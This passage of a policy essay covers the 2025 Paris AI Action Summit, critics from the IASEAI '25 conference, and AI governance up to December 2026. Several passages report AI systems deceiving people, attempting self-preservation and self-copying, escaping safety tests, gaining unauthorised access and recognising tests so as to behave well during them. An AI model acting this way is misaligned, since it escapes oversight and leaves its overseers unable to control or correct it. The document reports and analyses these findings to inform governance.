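The United States did not sign the statement and gave no official reason. Many observers attributed this to the statement's language about diversity and inclusion, which the new administration disliked. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had predicted as much when he read the leaked draft. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported another possible reason during the summit, which was that Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, France refused two of the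 three conditions, because the final text mentions both the environment and the UN. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office. American pressure may have contributed to that omission, but Bouverot's own views are enough to explain it.

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Law Gazette remarked that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Campos and Touzet thought Britain's refusal might show that it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Another possible explanation is that Britain did not want to oppose Washington. Bradley had advised before the summit that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should "strongly consider also declining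 to sign". Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters only that Britain would sign what was in its national interest, which is consistent with either explanation.

According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, had also called on countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. By refusing to sign, the United States therefore did what a leading safety group had asked, although its government wanted less regulation.

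### Complaints from people who had been at IASEAI '25

Russell was harshest about the leaked draft, calling its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Around the same time, in the statement that accompanied the association's call, he praised "the cooperative spirit" of the summit series. He later told the Financial Times, "You cannot have innovation without safety", as quoted in MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025).

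The complaint about negligence concerns an omission that anyone can check. The complaint about innovation is a separate, economic claim, which Russell had supported earlier with the example of Boeing. Taken literally, it is too strong, because AI companies had been innovating very quickly without the guarantees he wanted. It is more plausible as a claim about whether innovation can last, since one terrible accident can set back a whole industry.

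Tegmark told AFP on the eve of the summit that there was "a big fork in the road" in Paris, according to The News International. Afterwards he complained that the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. According to Knott's notes, he said the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached there about the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He also called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" in a Taipei Times column (2025).

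Tegmark's best evidence is that countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm and problems of control at Bletchley but not in Paris. However, he made Bletchley sound more radical than it was, since its declaration is about "frontier AI" and contains no consensus on smarter-than-human systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares Tegmark's concern, wrote more carefully that Bletchley took the possibility of AGI seriously "at least implicitly".

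Knott objected that the statement "doesn't say anything concrete about AI risks, and AI safety" and leaves out even the International AI Safety Report. Speakers at a workshop of national AI safety institutes, which he attended during the summit week, called the summit "a wasted opportunity". They thought it should have given more time to the report and had AI companies present their safety procedures for outsiders to criticise. Knott wanted future summits to centre on such reports and to impose "real, auditable constraints" on the big developers' systems.

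Paul Salmon studies human factors (how people and technology work together) at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. After attending the conference he wrote *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety* for The Conversation. The full text also appears as the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. Salmon attributed the charge that the summit had favoured commerce over safety to "critics". His own argument was that governments and the public disregard the dangers because they believe five comforting myths:

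- AGI is just science fiction. Salmon conceded that nobody has built it and perhaps nobody will, but many experts think it is close.
- We needn't worry much about current AI. Salmon replied that it already plays a part in fatal crashes, suicides, biased decisions and disinformation, and that MIT's AI Incident Tracker shows the harms rising.
- Current AI isn't clever, so it is easy to control. But existing systems have shown deceit, collusion, hacking and attempts at self-preservation, and these can hurt people whether or not they count as intelligence.
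- Regulation is enough. Salmon thought it was crucial, but wanted standards, training, evaluation and incident reporting too.
- The AI itself creates the risk. For Salmon the danger comes from a whole system of people, organisations and machines, so controls have to cover the interactions between them, including those between AI agents.

He overstated his answer to the first myth by writing that AGI "will eventually be with us" after conceding that it might never arrive. Even so, the myths about science fiction and easy control resemble what Bouverot had said. The other three are weak criticisms of the summit, because its organisers had made present-day effects their main subject and people who prefer tools to rules would agree that regulation isn't enough.

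The summit had other prominent critics, whom published accounts of IASEAI '25 do not list as participants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. Andrea Miotti of Control AI said the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, describing the meeting as coordination against safety.

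Some critics did not want a return to the Bletchley summit's focus on existential threats. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from them but still thought the summit had missed its opportunity. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that the summit presented AI as a tool for sustainability while AI was straining the climate. They also disliked the prominence of military AI on the agenda, though the summit's statement covers only civil uses.

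### Checking the complaint

The critics have a strong case on the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, so the summit was the obvious occasion to check whether they had. Campos and Touzet write that the programme excluded this follow-up. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, organisations that wanted to discuss the frameworks hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around the city.

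The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the companies after the deadline of 10 February and found that ten of the 16 had missed some part of their promise, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the same results into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. The best grade was Anthropic's B-minus, and the watchdog considered every company's risk thresholds vague, so full compliance did not mean a good framework. The statement also does nothing to make the existing commitments compatible with each other, which had been Bouverot's stated aim.

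The complaint about the International AI Safety Report also holds, with a qualification. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both write that the main summit confined it to a back room. But Bengio had presented it during the official science programme a few days earlier, so the hosts did include it, though not in front of the leaders. AI for Good found the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit focused on tools, and reports that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

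Reich's word, "demotion", fits the evidence better than some of the stronger language. Transformer went too far in writing that Paris had ignored the promises of Bletchley and Seoul "entirely", as did Ó hÉigeartaigh in writing that discussions of risk were "excised". The signatories at least acknowledged the promises, and there was a lot of discussion of risk in Paris that week. The Future of Life Institute backed a new platform for mapping the major risks of AI, which launched on the Sunday before the summit. China's AI safety association held its own event, where Tegmark called for cooperation with the United States and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao spoke about studying and mitigating hazards.

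Little of this discussion reached the people who signed the statement, however. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers had promised trusted AI "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources maintained that the statement built on the earlier declarations, but it is hard to find anything in the text that does so, apart from compliments to them.

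It is less certain that France could have obtained a stronger text. Vance was very unlikely to have signed one that called for binding rules. But Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a narrow agreement on the security of the most advanced models would threaten American policy less than broad regulation of AI across society. The United States did not sign the final text even though it left out extreme risks.

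### The replies

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed with the critics that the summit had sidelined safety, but he welcomed the change. In his account, open letters in 2023 about pausing AI and preventing extinction left politicians embarrassed to endorse such fears and afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the elastic term "AI safety". The term let them work on national security, cybersecurity and disinformation while keeping the "doomers" content. But people kept associating it with extinction, and he thought this distracted from the real dangers.

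MacCarthy still wanted governments to have some oversight of AI companies. He thought that AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, spread disinformation and carry out cyberattacks, and that developers had to manage these risks in the models themselves. He praised the British and American safety institutes for testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, hoped the American one would survive, and wanted testers to keep examining algorithmic bias. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which he took as a sign that governments were refocusing on genuine risks. He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the Paris statement, because their signatures would have confirmed the change.

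This defence is weak because most of the risks MacCarthy considers real are also missing from the Paris statement. Of his three main examples, it includes only disinformation, under the term "information integrity". The Seoul commitments, which the Paris summit did not follow up, were one of the few international instruments that dealt with the other two. MacCarthy was also wrong that Seoul had excluded nearly every other concern, since innovation and inclusion were among its core themes. The British institute's new name is better evidence for his view, but Britain still took loss of control seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

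MacCarthy's argument depends on treating loss of control as pure speculation that a summit can drop without harm. But the experiments of December 2024 suggest that governments can test models for signs of it, much as they test whether models can help with weapons.

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser and a member of the summit's steering committee, defended a broader idea of what the summit was for. She spoke at Macron's dinner for leaders and executives at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, with Vance among the guests. Tech Policy Press published the speech as *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025). The first fallacy was that the purpose of AI is efficiency and scale. Nelson considered these functions of AI and said its purpose should be to benefit people. The second was that society must trade safety for progress, or rights for innovation. She said environmental standards had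 led to the catalytic converter and aviation rules had produced safer aircraft. The third was that public benefits are inevitable. She argued that markets alone won't deliver them, so governments and civil society have to cultivate them, together with the people whose lives AI will change.

Nelson's point about the false trade-off is nearly the same as Russell's about innovation, and she credited research on aligning AI with human values with "sharper methods and better models", so her speech was not a case against the safety advocates. She named discrimination, insecurity and social division as threats but did not mention loss of control. Her speech is good evidence that the hosts' wider agenda had a serious purpose beyond promoting French industry. Vance rejected much of it the next morning.

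She was too quick to dismiss trade-offs, though. Catalytic converters made cars cleaner but more expensive, and Russell's proposed guarantees would have kept the best AI models off the market for some time. Such trade-offs may well be worth making, but a government that denies they exist will find it hard to persuade the people who bear the burden.

CAIP's criticism was milder and concerned the conference. It supported safety rules and thought voluntary commitments had proved insufficient. Its representative found the discussions "focused and urgent", but wrote that a debate only "among those who already agree on the need for regulation" was not enough to make AI safe. CAIP wanted advocates to engage people who worried about competitiveness or national security, or who distrusted government oversight in general. It suggested rules that these people might accept, with strict requirements for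 high-risk uses and few for the rest.

IASEAI could have found sceptics nearby, since Jordan and LeCun were speaking at the official science days on the same dates. A debate between them and Russell would have tested both sides, though it would probably not have changed the Paris statement, which was already in draft. Knott asked, more practically, how the content of the conference and the other side events could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders".

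## What became of the demands, March 2025 to December 2026

Over the 22 months after IASEAI '25, many more governments came to accept that people could lose control of AI, but few of them passed laws about it. Nothing suggests that the association's call caused the change, and the behaviour of newer AI systems is a more likely reason.

### Recognition of the risk

Before the Paris summit, Bouverot had said there was "no evidence" of a risk of losing control of AI. Bengio's team returned to the question in the second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026. Broadly, they judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control but were getting better at some of the necessary skills, such as working without supervision. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. The United States withheld its support from this edition.

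Bouverot could cite the first of these findings in her defence. The finding about tests is more awkward for her, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so a lack of bad results proves little. This finding also weakens the statistical guarantee that Russell wants from developers.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint statement on frontier AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they wrote that capable systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In the experiments of December 2024, models had tried to copy themselves and failed. Escaping a test is still far from escaping all human control, since engineers can shut the system down afterwards. But repeating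 Bouverot's remark in late 2026 would have meant contradicting the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, who both signed the statement.

In November Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, asked the institute to publish its letter to him. He said the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Governments have come closer to meeting the demand for recognition than any other demand in IASEAI's call.

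### Binding standards

The EU has both extended and delayed its AI Act since the Paris summit. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks.

The delay applies to duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Most of the duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The postponement does more damage to the cause of people like Mitchell, who worry about biased algorithms already in use, than to the rules on frontier models, which matter most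 to Russell and are little affected.

The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law makes part of the Seoul commitments binding there, although each company still chooses its own risk thresholds.

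None of these laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. In September, the 21 countries asked for something closer to that: mandatory testing before launch, and assessment by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. The signatories can make such rules, but so far they had only called for them. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission two months after the EU had postponed its own high-risk duties. The two decisions concern different systems, so they do not conflict, but the delay shows that introducing binding rules on time is harder than calling for them.

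Britain did not sign and wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for an agreement protects British companies from rules that their foreign rivals escape, but it also lets any large country delay British legislation by refusing to agree.

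### Disruption and public research

Progress on preventing institutional and social disruption is hard to find. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the successor to Paris, AI companies promised to help collect evidence on how AI affects jobs, productivity and skills, according to Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty*. Such data might help a government respond to disruption, but collecting it does not prevent disruption.

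Public money for safety research has grown from a very low base. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with some of the money coming from companies and philanthropists. At the Paris summit, Macron had announced about 6,000 times as much private investment in French AI. The latest British Budget provides £500 million on top of the £200 million in the last spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But the new sum covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, so most of it may have little to do with the research IASEAI asked for.

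### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In 2024, Russell had proposed red lines for the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained none. Thousands of people who took part in the summit's consultation and a related poll had given priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI", according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

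On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa told a high-level UN meeting in New York about a new campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce those bans. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. They included Hinton, Stiglitz, Ressa and Bengio, who had all been keynote speakers at IASEAI '25, as well as nine former heads of state or ministers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

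The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Russell was therefore close to the campaign, but the release does not name IASEAI as a lead organiser. In his statement of support, he repeated his February line about the biggest event in human history and added that "world powers" had to "act decisively" to ensure it wasn't the last.

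The campaign did not choose specific red lines. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) lists its suggestions, including that AI should never launch nuclear attacks, carry out mass surveillance or impersonate humans. The OECD-hosted article distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on uses restricts people, for example by prohibiting them from using AI to impersonate someone. A ban on behaviours restricts the system's design, for example by requiring that a chatbot be unable to pass itself off as human, even when instructed to.

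A ban on a behaviour needs a definition precise enough to test. Regulators would define what is clearly acceptable and what clearly isn't, then use analysis and test cases to shrink the grey area. This looks feasible for a system that copies itself without permission, since copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that requests more computing power may just need it for its assigned task.

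The developer then has to prove that its system will not cross the line. The makers of today's language models probably cannot do that, according to the article. Nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough, and a low average failure rate isn't sufficient because attackers deliberately search for the rare prompts that defeat a safeguard. The article still recommends setting the requirement first, as regulators do for nuclear plants, and leaving developers to work out how to meet it. This approach has the same drawback as the guarantees Russell demanded at IASEAI '25, so governments that host leading AI companies have an obvious reason not to sign.

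By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The campaign's written demand was for red lines that were already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", which was never likely in 15 months. Armangau reports that its backers hoped for less, with a UN resolution under way by then and treaty negotiations able to start. But in September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking governments to agree on red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

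### New Delhi

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration attracted more support than the Paris statement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn counted 86 supporting countries, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign in Paris. In *India AI Summit*, the Indian think tank CPPR later counted 91 countries and international organisations.

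The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate it. Critics found the text too generic to protect the public. Brookings (2026) took the American signature as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The White House official Michael Kratsios stated that opposition bluntly: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

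Thirteen AI companies also endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, promising to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and local settings. In the similarly named Seoul commitments, companies had promised to set limits beyond which they would not develop a model. Time noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on risk. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that the summit had avoided hard risks and created no means of enforcement. The complaint that Paris had sidelined safety applies at least as well to New Delhi, so France was not the only host to set such an agenda.

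Russell attended anyway. He told AFP that "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue", in an interview that Courthouse News published as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He believed that the heads of the main AI companies each wanted to "disarm" but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. He thought governments therefore had to act, and he called their failure to do so "a total dereliction of duty".

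That is a good argument for rules that cover every company in a country. But governments face the same problem with each other, because one that restrains its own companies may fear losing the race to another country. Russell needs the United States and China to agree, and Kratsios rejected global governance three days after the interview.

### New proposals, September to November 2026

The 21 countries that signed the September statement also asked UN members to consider a new international body. It would set standards, check compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and Japan did not sign, nor did France and India, the hosts of the Paris summit.

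On the same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Macron also spoke, with a different emphasis than in Paris. He wanted countries to be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors", though he also wanted France to compete in building them.

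Burnham's plan is to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. He announced four guardrails on 30 November:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

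The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham thought waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The first three guardrails return to subjects from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the third would add the outside checks that the Seoul commitments lacked. But Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding. The G20 normally works by consensus, and the United States is a member, so a binding text looks unlikely while Trump is president. A voluntary compact could still be useful if the independent experts got real access to the models.

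A week earlier, Barbados had hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Bengio had argued before Paris that a summit could both spread AI's benefits and address extreme risks, as the Bridgetown agenda did.

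### IASEAI after its first conference

IASEAI held its second conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in the last week of February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the three-day conference, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reported that Russell spoke there of "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act. He asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was trying to build AGI and its systems had failed the tests put in place and behaved dangerously. He meant that this was already happening, and his examples included AI agents that escaped human control or plotted to. The test results need careful examination because, as a sceptic could point out, researchers design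 many of these tests to provoke bad behaviour. But Russell's complaint was that governments had set no consequence for failing them.

IASEAI (2026) published the conference's proceedings in July, with 58 items. Some relate directly to the call's demands, such as a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, and a paper on the lack of coordination between frontier safety policies. Others cover privacy, mental health and whether AI companies' environmental policies match their actual impact. One paper discusses how to unite research on AI safety and AI ethics, which the association has been trying to do since it chose its name.

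The association now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, and affiliated organisations from industry, universities and civil society. Its new council sets policy in four areas: community, research, policy and education. Helen McElhinney, who runs CDAC Network, chairs a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is shaping decisions about them.

In March 2026 Russell, as the association's president, signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former leaders. Bengio, Ressa, Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who had sat on the Paris summit's steering committee, also signed. The signatories warned of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but also of surveillance, discrimination and the strain data centres put on water supplies. They wanted AI safety to expand to cover AI's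 social, political and economic effects. Bouverot had also asked for a broader conversation, but the signatories still included the extreme risks.
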